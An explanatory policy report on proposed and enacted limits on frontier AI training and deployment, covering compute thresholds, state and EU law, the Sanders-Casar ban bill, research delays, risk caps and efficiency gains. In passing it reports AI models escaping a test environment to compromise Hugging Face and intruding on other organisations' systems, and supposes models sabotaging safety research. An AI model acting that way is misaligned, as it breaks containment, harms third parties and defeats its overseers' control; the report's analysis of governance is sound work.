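# Durable binding limits on frontier AI training and deployment, and whether AI companies can be trusted to set them

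## What a binding limit on frontier AI is, and what the law now requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, work through problems in many steps and, increasingly, operate a computer on their own. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some legislators, scientists and campaigners want the law to stop these models from growing past a certain point, or at least to slow them down. They worry that a capable enough model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks on its own, or escape the control of the company that built it. Opponents answer that a limit would deprive the public of the technology's benefits and let foreign rivals take the lead. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*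 (2026), 64% of Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that AI was developing "too fast", while members of Congress had not yet agreed on the core of a bill.

Whoever drafts such a limit has to decide what it attaches to: the making of a model, its use, or both.

### Training, compute and deployment

Training is the process that produces a model. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The text is split into tokens, each roughly three-quarters of a word. Afterwards the developer trains the model further on narrower material (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

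Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the sort computers do with decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameter costs about 4 more. So:

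training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At a sustained 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that would take one chip about 3,000 years, or 16,000 chips about ten weeks. The total falls between the two thresholds lawmakers have mostly adopted, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in the American states. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

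Compute appeals to lawmakers largely because a company can calculate it before a training run begins, when there is no model to test. But it measures effort and is only a rough guide to danger. The count also depends on what a statute includes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, but does not mention the compute used to run the finished model.

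Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either publicly or inside the company. In a public release, the company offers the model through an app or a paid interface for programmers, or publishes the weights so that anyone can run a copy. In internal use, the company's own staff and software use the model, often before the public has heard of it. The California Legislature defined "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and excluded access that is mainly for development or evaluation. A company that trains a very powerful model and keeps it in-house has therefore not deployed it under the statute, although some separate clauses on internal use still apply. A limit on release alone would not stop that company from training the model or using it internally.

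### Thresholds, ceilings and powers to block a release

A number of FLOP in a law is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply but training stays lawful. People often mistake it for a compute ceiling, a cap above which nobody may train at all. A power to block a release lets an official examine a particular model and decide whether it may be released, without requiring a compute figure.

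Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the law sets a threshold at 10^26, the company files the required paperwork and goes ahead. If the law sets a ceiling at 10^26, the company must shrink the run or break the law. If an official can block releases, the company can do a run of any size but finds out later whether it may release the model. Unlike a ceiling, which is a rule fixed in advance, a blocking power leaves each case to the official's discretion.

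Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from January 2027 "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* contains almost the same sentence. The Illinois requirement is a registration duty rather than a license, because the section gives the agency no ground for refusing a truthful statement. The statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contact persons, though the agency may ask for more. A company that fails to file owes its unpaid fees and $1,000 a day. The daily charge comes to $365,000 over a year, for firms that by definition take in more than $500 million.

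### Binding and durable

A limit is binding when someone other than the firm enforces it, with penalties or by physical means such as control over the supply of chips. A company's published promise to stop at some point, even if sincere, is not binding because the company can withdraw it. Penalties must also be severe enough to deter the firm, so a fine it would gladly pay in order to go ahead does not make a limit binding.

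A binding limit is also durable if it keeps restraining the same conduct for decades, through new technology and new governments. The obvious danger is repeal, and the usual remedy is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary decision. A limit can also fail without being repealed, because technology has changed what its words cover or because nobody enforces it.

A limit can be binding without being durable, as a US export-control directive showed in June 2026. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Slaughter and May's interview with lawyers at the firm Cravath, recounts the episode. After concerns that users could get around the safety features of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so on 12 June it suspended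 both models for everyone. On 26 June more than 100 approved American organizations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted all the restrictions except those on Mythos for organizations outside the United States.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the lower of the two thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose a systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. Developers may still train models in this class, but they must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

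The Act adds a power over the market. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which could plausibly change a decision. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. They apply to models on the European market, and a model that a developer keeps for its own research is largely outside the Act.

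### California, New York and Illinois

The three American statutes share a core, much of it word for word. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

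A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. It also sends the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The differences lie mostly in deadlines and checks:

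| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

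In December 2026, only California's duties are in force. The information on New York's fines comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, published in November, when the state opened its registration portal.

These laws set no safety standard of their own. The company decides which capabilities would concern it and what measures it would take, and the state can fine it for departing from what it wrote. California's law also lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that promised in its framework to halt training at some danger point would be legally bound by that promise only until it amended the framework. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Developers below the revenue threshold have duties too, such as reporting incidents,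 but the fines in California and Illinois do not apply to them.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than the term suggests. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, if a model broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage, the incident would not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

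All of this was deliberate. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis described its successor as taking "a very light-touch approach" centered on transparency. Illinois has gone furthest, by requiring an audit. Auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three statutes as a set that looks deliberately coordinated, with Illinois adding the audit that the other two lack.

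The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest thing to a binding limit in any of the three states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of an amendment, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article before the ban took effect and replaced it with one close to California's text. The new list of developers' duties contains no ban on risky releases.

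### The federal government, and the missing ceiling

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers models based on their cyber capabilities rather than compute. It tells agencies to build a classified test of those capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Slaughter and May, and the administration shortened the period after industry objected. Under Section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authority for any mandatory license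 or preclearance. Congress could still create one by statute, and a later president could revoke the order unilaterally. Bills with mandatory audits and shutdown powers are pending, and a White House accord that company heads signed in September is voluntary.

None of these laws caps training compute. A developer in the EU, California, New York or Illinois may lawfully train a model of any size if it meets its paperwork and safety duties. The best-known AI laws elsewhere have no cap either. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses training compute to trigger safety duties, and China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public. There is no known compute ceiling in force anywhere, though this is not based on a search of every country's statutes.

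Anyone who proposes a binding limit has to explain how it could last and who should set it. New York's ban on risky releases did not last until its starting date, and the California Legislature wrote SB 53 not to apply where federal law preempts it. The state laws leave the content of safety frameworks to the companies, which know their own models best and have the most to lose from a strict rule. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, the Associated Press reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argues that technology executives cannot be relied on to police themselves.

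## What the main proposals would restrict

Since July 2026, members of Congress, a small research group and the head of a leading AI company have proposed limits that go further than the state laws. Depending on the proposal, the limits apply to the size of a training run, the share of a company's chips that may go to its own research, the age of the models that help with that research, the danger a model poses, or its release. None of the proposals is law, and the bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

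### A ceiling with a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill combines a temporary pause based on compute with a permanent ban based on what a system can do.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposed pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. The pause would make this number a ceiling on compute, whereas the European Union uses it as a threshold for paperwork and safety duties.

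Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Meta published that model's weights, so on a plain reading, a hospital that fine-tuned its own copy during the pause would be breaking the law.

A company could still do useful work below the ceiling. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 operations, or 9.6 × 10^24, just under the ceiling. The company could also train several such models for different jobs and connect them, teach a small model to imitate the answers of a large one it already owns, or move the work abroad. How many of these options the law would block depends on whose operations the regulator adds together. The company would count its own operations, so inspectors would need records of its chips and their running time to check the total.

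The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, so its length would depend on people who may not share the sponsors' aims. Congress could prolong it for years by underfunding the department. An administration friendly to the industry could end it within months by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. The department's secretary would also adjust the 10^25 threshold every year.

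After the pause, the bill would work more like a licensing law. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorization to develop a qualifying model and a separate approval to deploy it. The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The compute threshold would then determine only which models officials reviewed, and the officials would decide what to allow.

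The sponsors changed the permanent ban's definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Today's models arguably match people at a broad range of written tasks, so the early wording might have banned products on sale. The later wording is harder to meet, but neither summary specifies whether to compare systems with an average adult or a leading specialist, or how to count domains.

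A system would also qualify if it were capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test that directly, so the department would have to infer it from narrower tests of abilities such as hacking and deception. A company could contest the inference or avoid running the tests that would reveal those abilities.

The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its intellectual property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. No company would treat these penalties as a cost of doing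 business, as it might treat a $1 million fine. But a prosecutor might hesitate to dissolve one of the country's largest companies over a disputed count of operations, and the threat of dissolution would deter companies less if they expected that hesitation.

Sanders's office cites recent accidents to justify the bill. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had got into other organizations' systems during tests. Some AI company employees also support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who spoke only for himself, as calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. According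 to the same article, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece, accepts that the dangers should be taken seriously but objects to having a cabinet agency decide which AI systems may proceed, because the writer fears that politics would shape those decisions. The objection is strongest for the period after the pause, when the agency would judge individual models. During the pause, the same rule would apply to everyone above the threshold.

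### Minimum shares of a company's compute

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, looked for limits that the US government could impose with little preparation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for approved purposes, a cap on the models that may help with AI research, and a maximum level of risk. They would start with the simplest option and move toward better ones that are harder to run, choosing either the compute shares or the research cap. They call the proposals tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them.

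The compute shares restrict what a company does with its chips. At least 70%, for example, would go to external inference, which means running finished models for outside users. At least 25% would go to safety research that the company carries out in the open. Take a company with 100 units of compute:

- 70 units or more serve outside users.
- 25 units or more go to published safety work.
- 5 units at most remain for everything else, including training more capable models and running models for the company's own researchers.

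If the company had been using 40 units for customers, 5 for safety and 55 for everything else, the rule would cut that last amount by a factor of 11, to 5. Because the rule sets percentages, this amount would grow as the company added chips. It would reach 15 units if the company tripled its chips to 300, and it would be back to 55 at 1,100. The minimums therefore limit how fast capability may grow, but not how far. A minimum of 100% for outside users would leave nothing for training, and Lifland and colleagues suggest this as one way to enforce their temporary pause.

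Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares. For the safety portion, they would check only that the company had published its code and outputs, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether a given experiment improves safety or capability, which experts often dispute. A company could use some of its 25 units to make its models more capable, but it would be giving the results to its competitors. A statute would still have to specify what happens to a company that misses its minimums.

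A company could most obviously get round the rule by selling computing time to a friendly start-up that runs experiments with the company's models and shares the findings. This would formally count as external inference. The company could also keep its ordinary users' conversations and train on them later, so some of the 70 units would also serve its research. And if its researchers found more efficient methods, it could do more with the 5 free units every year. For this last reason, AI Futures wants the government to measure the leading models' capabilities and adjust the minimums in response. It suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to game. These adjustments would require official judgement, which the rule otherwise needs little of.

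### A delay before new models help to build the next ones

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. The worry is that this will lead to recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people directing each step. A mandatory delay would let a company finish a new model, and perhaps sell it, but the company would have to wait before using it for AI research.

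Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants such a delay in federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

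He proposes a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay of its own and drafted a bill. Under AI Futures' version, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least about nine months earlier.

If a company finished a model on 1 January 2027, the nine-month rule would bar its use in AI research until 1 October. A 60-day wait would end on 2 March and a 90-day wait on 1 April. How much this slows the company depends on how fast its models are improving. If the length of the tasks its best model can handle doubles every four months, a nine-month delay would leave its researchers with a model that handles tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one can. The figure would be about 70% with a 60-day delay and 60% with a 90-day delay. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would be less than a twentieth under the nine-month rule. A fixed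 delay therefore restricts a company more as progress speeds up, which is when supporters of the delay most want it to.

A second reason, from Lifland and colleagues, is that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage safety research or shape its successor to share its own aims instead of its developer's. Keeping the newest models away from that work would delay when any of them could do so.

An auditor would have to establish when a model finished training and whether anyone used it for AI research, and both are hard to determine. Developers often keep training a model after its release, so a company might declare a model finished in January, improve it with reinforcement learning until September, and present it in October as nine months old. A law could restart the clock after every change, but it would then have to exempt trivial ones, and companies would argue about which changes were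 trivial. It is also unclear what counts as AI research. An engineer who asks the new model to speed up a database may be helping to prepare training data, and the company could have the new model write examples to train an older, permitted model. An auditor could catch much of this by reading the logs of internal use, but would need extensive access.

### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei presents his speed limits as an alternative to a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was not possible. Anthropic had supported a pause in June 2026, Fortune reported, if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed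 to stop on the same terms.

The sponsors of the ban reply that slowing down is not enough. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff has to hit the brakes, not "just ease up on the gas pedal". Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In his statement, he listed AI's capacity to develop new AI among the abilities that the bill would halt immediately. Amodei would allow a new model to be used for that work after a wait of two or three months, but Casar would not allow it at all.

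Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can make AI safe during a slowdown. An extra 90 days per model could help a lot if the main problem is that companies skip tests because they are in a hurry, but it would only postpone the problem if nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. The accidents that Sanders's office cites are consistent with both views, because they involved containment failures that a more careful company might have prevented and models doing things their developers had not intended.

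Foreign competition is the other point in dispute. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states applies most strongly to a pause by the United States alone, but the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements under which nobody builds superintelligence. AI Futures argues that even a domestic limit would slow China. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal their designs, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This is plausible for a short delay, but the effect would probably fade over a long pause, because a rival with nothing new to copy has more reason to do its own research.

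President Trump opposes any such limit. He told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," though he appeared to be using the word to mean AI in general.

### A maximum level of risk

Operations, percentages and waiting times are all stand-ins for danger. AI Futures thinks a direct limit on danger would be the best option if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum. AI Futures gives the example that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

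Under a limit of this kind, a company benefits from safety improvements that the cruder rules don't count. Lifland and colleagues give the example of companies agreeing to use an AI method that is ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower every company's score. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe could go ahead without waiting.

The example limit of 1% a month is less strict than it sounds. A company that ran at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). If five companies did so, and their risks were independent, the combined risk for the year would be about 45%. A government would have to hold each of the five to less than 0.02% a month to keep their combined risk below 1% a year. Assessors have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate these risks, so the risk estimates would rest on their opinions, and competent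 assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. AI Futures concedes that this subjectivity makes the option less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

The closest bill to it in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Department of Commerce license independent verification organizations and require the biggest developers to retain one. The requirement would apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations if, over the previous three years, they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verification organization would examine the developer's safety framework and its handling of risk, including risk from models it uses only internally.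 It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

The state laws leave each company to set its own standard, but the FRONTIER Act requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose assessors expect a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and see a 1% chance that it causes $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes, though a limit on risk alone might forbid it. A company can also pass without making its model any safer, by persuading the assessors that the benefits will be larger.

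A developer might look for a lenient assessor or hold back awkward evidence, and the bill has some protection against both. Assessors must describe any material limit on their access. An assessor would lose its license if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Developers that break the bill's rules on frameworks and reporting could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. For a violation lasting a year, that comes to as much as $365 million, more than a fifth of average annual revenue for the smallest company that would need an assessor.

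One weakness of the bill is that the official in charge may raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it. If researchers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover them.

### A power to halt deployment

A halt order applies to a single model. Two House bills from July 2026 take this approach. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, and it would require the companies to build the technical means to do so in advance.

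The FRONTIER Act also provides for a halt to deployment, but its definitions leave room for argument about when one is justified. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk, much as in the state laws, as any "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on a large enough scale. If an official relied on this definition to stop a model, the company would argue that the harm itself must be close, and the official could answer that the risk is present from the day the model exists. The wording better supports the official's reading, which would make the power broader than the word "imminent" suggests.

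The Attorney General would have a slower route through the courts. A large developer must follow its own published framework, which must explain how it decides whether to deploy a model. If the developer released a model that it should have held back under its framework, the Attorney General could seek an injunction. The developer could try to avoid this by rewriting the framework first and publishing a justification within 30 days. But the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to weaken them than under California's law.

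A company can avoid a halt on deployment by limiting a model to internal use and evaluation. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as narrowly as California's law does, so neither use counts. A company under a halt could go on using the model to build the next one, and might give a few hundred outsiders access as evaluation partners. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so an order against deployment would not have covered them. The Kill Switch Act may cover such uses, because its orders would apply to running models. Neither kind of order could recall weights already published.

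The table compares the five types of limit:

| | Precision | Ease of evasion | Reliance on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with a pause | High for the compute line, low for the definition of superintelligence | Moderate: train just under the line, or abroad | Low during the pause, high afterwards |
| Minimum compute shares | High for the percentages, lower for who counts as an outside user | Moderate: run research through a friendly customer | Moderate: officials adjust the minimums |
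| Delay before use in AI research | High for the waiting time, low for "finished" and "AI research" | Fairly easy without close auditing: keep improving an old model | Moderate: auditors classify each use |
| Maximum level of risk | Low: no agreed way to measure it | Moderate: find a lenient assessor or overstate the benefits | Very high |
| Power to halt deployment | Low until an official issues an order | Easy: keep the model in-house | High |

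## Why a fixed compute ceiling changes its effect over time

If a law passed in 2026 forbade training runs above 10^25 operations, developers could probably train a far more capable model within that limit by 2036, so the law would allow models that its sponsors wanted to prevent. Chips will also be cheaper by then, so the law would restrict companies that could not have afforded a run above the limit when it passed.

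### How better algorithms loosen a ceiling

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when researchers improve the design of the network, choose better training data, or find a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The usual measure is how much less compute a developer needs each year to match an older model. If the requirement falls to a third every year, efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year. Call this factor g. After t years under a ceiling C, a developer can build a model that would have taken this many operations with the methods available when the law passed:

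equivalent compute = C × g^t

With a g of 3, a ceiling of 10^25 operations would after ten years permit the equivalent of about 5.9 × 10^29, since 3^10 is 59,049. Today's leading models took roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so developers could lawfully build models well beyond any that now exist.

To hold capability constant, lawmakers would have to divide the ceiling of 10^25 operations by 59,049, lowering it to about 1.7 × 10^20. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second could finish such a run in five days. Inspectors can look for the large data centers that a run of 10^25 requires, but they could hardly monitor every chip in the country.

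### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because researchers measure different things.

The figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a formula for performance, based on model size and training data, to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, but from the price of running finished models. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Restricting the analysis to open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware left a factor of about 3. The agreement is weaker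 support than it looks, because a model that is cheaper to run is not always cheaper to train. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It estimates how much extra compute alone raises the score by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, where models share algorithms and data but differ in size. Leading models improved by about 0.3 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. A developer would need about six times as much compute to gain 0.3 points by size alone, so g is about 6. The range runs from 1 to 50 because the families give different estimates, such as 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason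 to exclude it.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what an earlier model could do. They come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could enforce limits on AI. The post groups models by capability and tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach each level fell. One method gives the title's 60× per year, and the median across levels gives 16×. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A critic in the online discussion called the results an overestimate, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, nevertheless agreed in an exchange with the author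 that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. The author conceded that an earlier belief in 3× had been based only on pretraining, the initial run on general text.

At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only 1.6x a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. This would make sense if most of the improvement came from better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggested in February 2026.

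The table uses these rates to show how long a ceiling of 10^25 would take to permit the equivalent of a 10^27 model.

| Yearly improvement (g) | What the estimate covers | Years until 10^25 does the work of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Fixed model size and data | 9.8 |
| 3 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Leading models on a combined benchmark scale | 2.6 |
| 16 | Catch-up progress, median | 1.7 |
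| 60 | Catch-up progress, highest estimate | 1.1 |

Under a new ceiling set below today's frontier, developers would be catching up with larger models that already exist, so the higher rates might apply at first. But catch-up progress comes partly from learning from stronger models, so the rate would probably fall once developers had caught up and had no stronger models to learn from. Extrapolating a factor of 60 over ten years therefore makes little sense.

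### Whether the gains would continue under a ceiling

All these estimates come from a period when training runs kept growing. A ceiling would stop that growth, and there is some evidence that efficiency would then improve more slowly.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including published figures for other improvements brought the total to about 76. Earlier work had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

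Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to improvements that help large runs much more than small ones. The main example is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that now underlies nearly all language models. In the experiments, it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 compared with an older design at a modest level of performance, and by a factor of 29 at a higher one. They extrapolate this to a 352-fold reduction at 2023 compute levels. In their reconstruction, two such scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

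The best evidence that a fixed ceiling would hold is that much of the gain in training efficiency seems to depend on scale. Developers held to 10^25 FLOP would keep the methods that already work at that scale but lose the additional savings that come from training ever larger models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), which builds on their work, calculates that the part of the gain that does not depend on scale was only about 9% a year. At that rate, training at the ceiling after ten years would be equivalent to training with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

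A ceiling might also make new methods harder to discover. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A researcher limited to small experiments may discard an idea whose benefits would appear only in a large run.

A ceiling of 10^25 operations would still leave researchers ample room to find something comparable to the transformer, because they could already see much of the transformer's advantage at about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues experimented with models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a model near the ceiling, and did not test better data or the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since 2023. A rate of 9% a year is therefore possible under a ceiling, but a legislature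 would be unwise to count on it.

The rate could also increase if AI systems took over much of the research. Tadepalli models this with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In the baseline case, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 that progress needs to sustain itself. Progress accelerates indefinitely in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute, which a ceiling might cause, would hold research back. Still, the result is a reason not to base a law on the assumption that g will stay constant.

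### Compute that the ceiling does not count

A developer can also improve a model with compute that falls outside the legal definition of training.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model often does better when it works through a problem at length, or makes many attempts and picks the best, than when it answers at once. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such "reasoning" models brought about the same gain as using ten times as much pretraining compute, but made the models much more expensive to run. Tadepalli cites a similar trade-off, in which a developer who uses 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the compute per answer by a factor of ten. If the trade-off also works in reverse, a company limited to 10^25 could match a 10^27 model by using 10 to 100 times as much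 compute on each answer.

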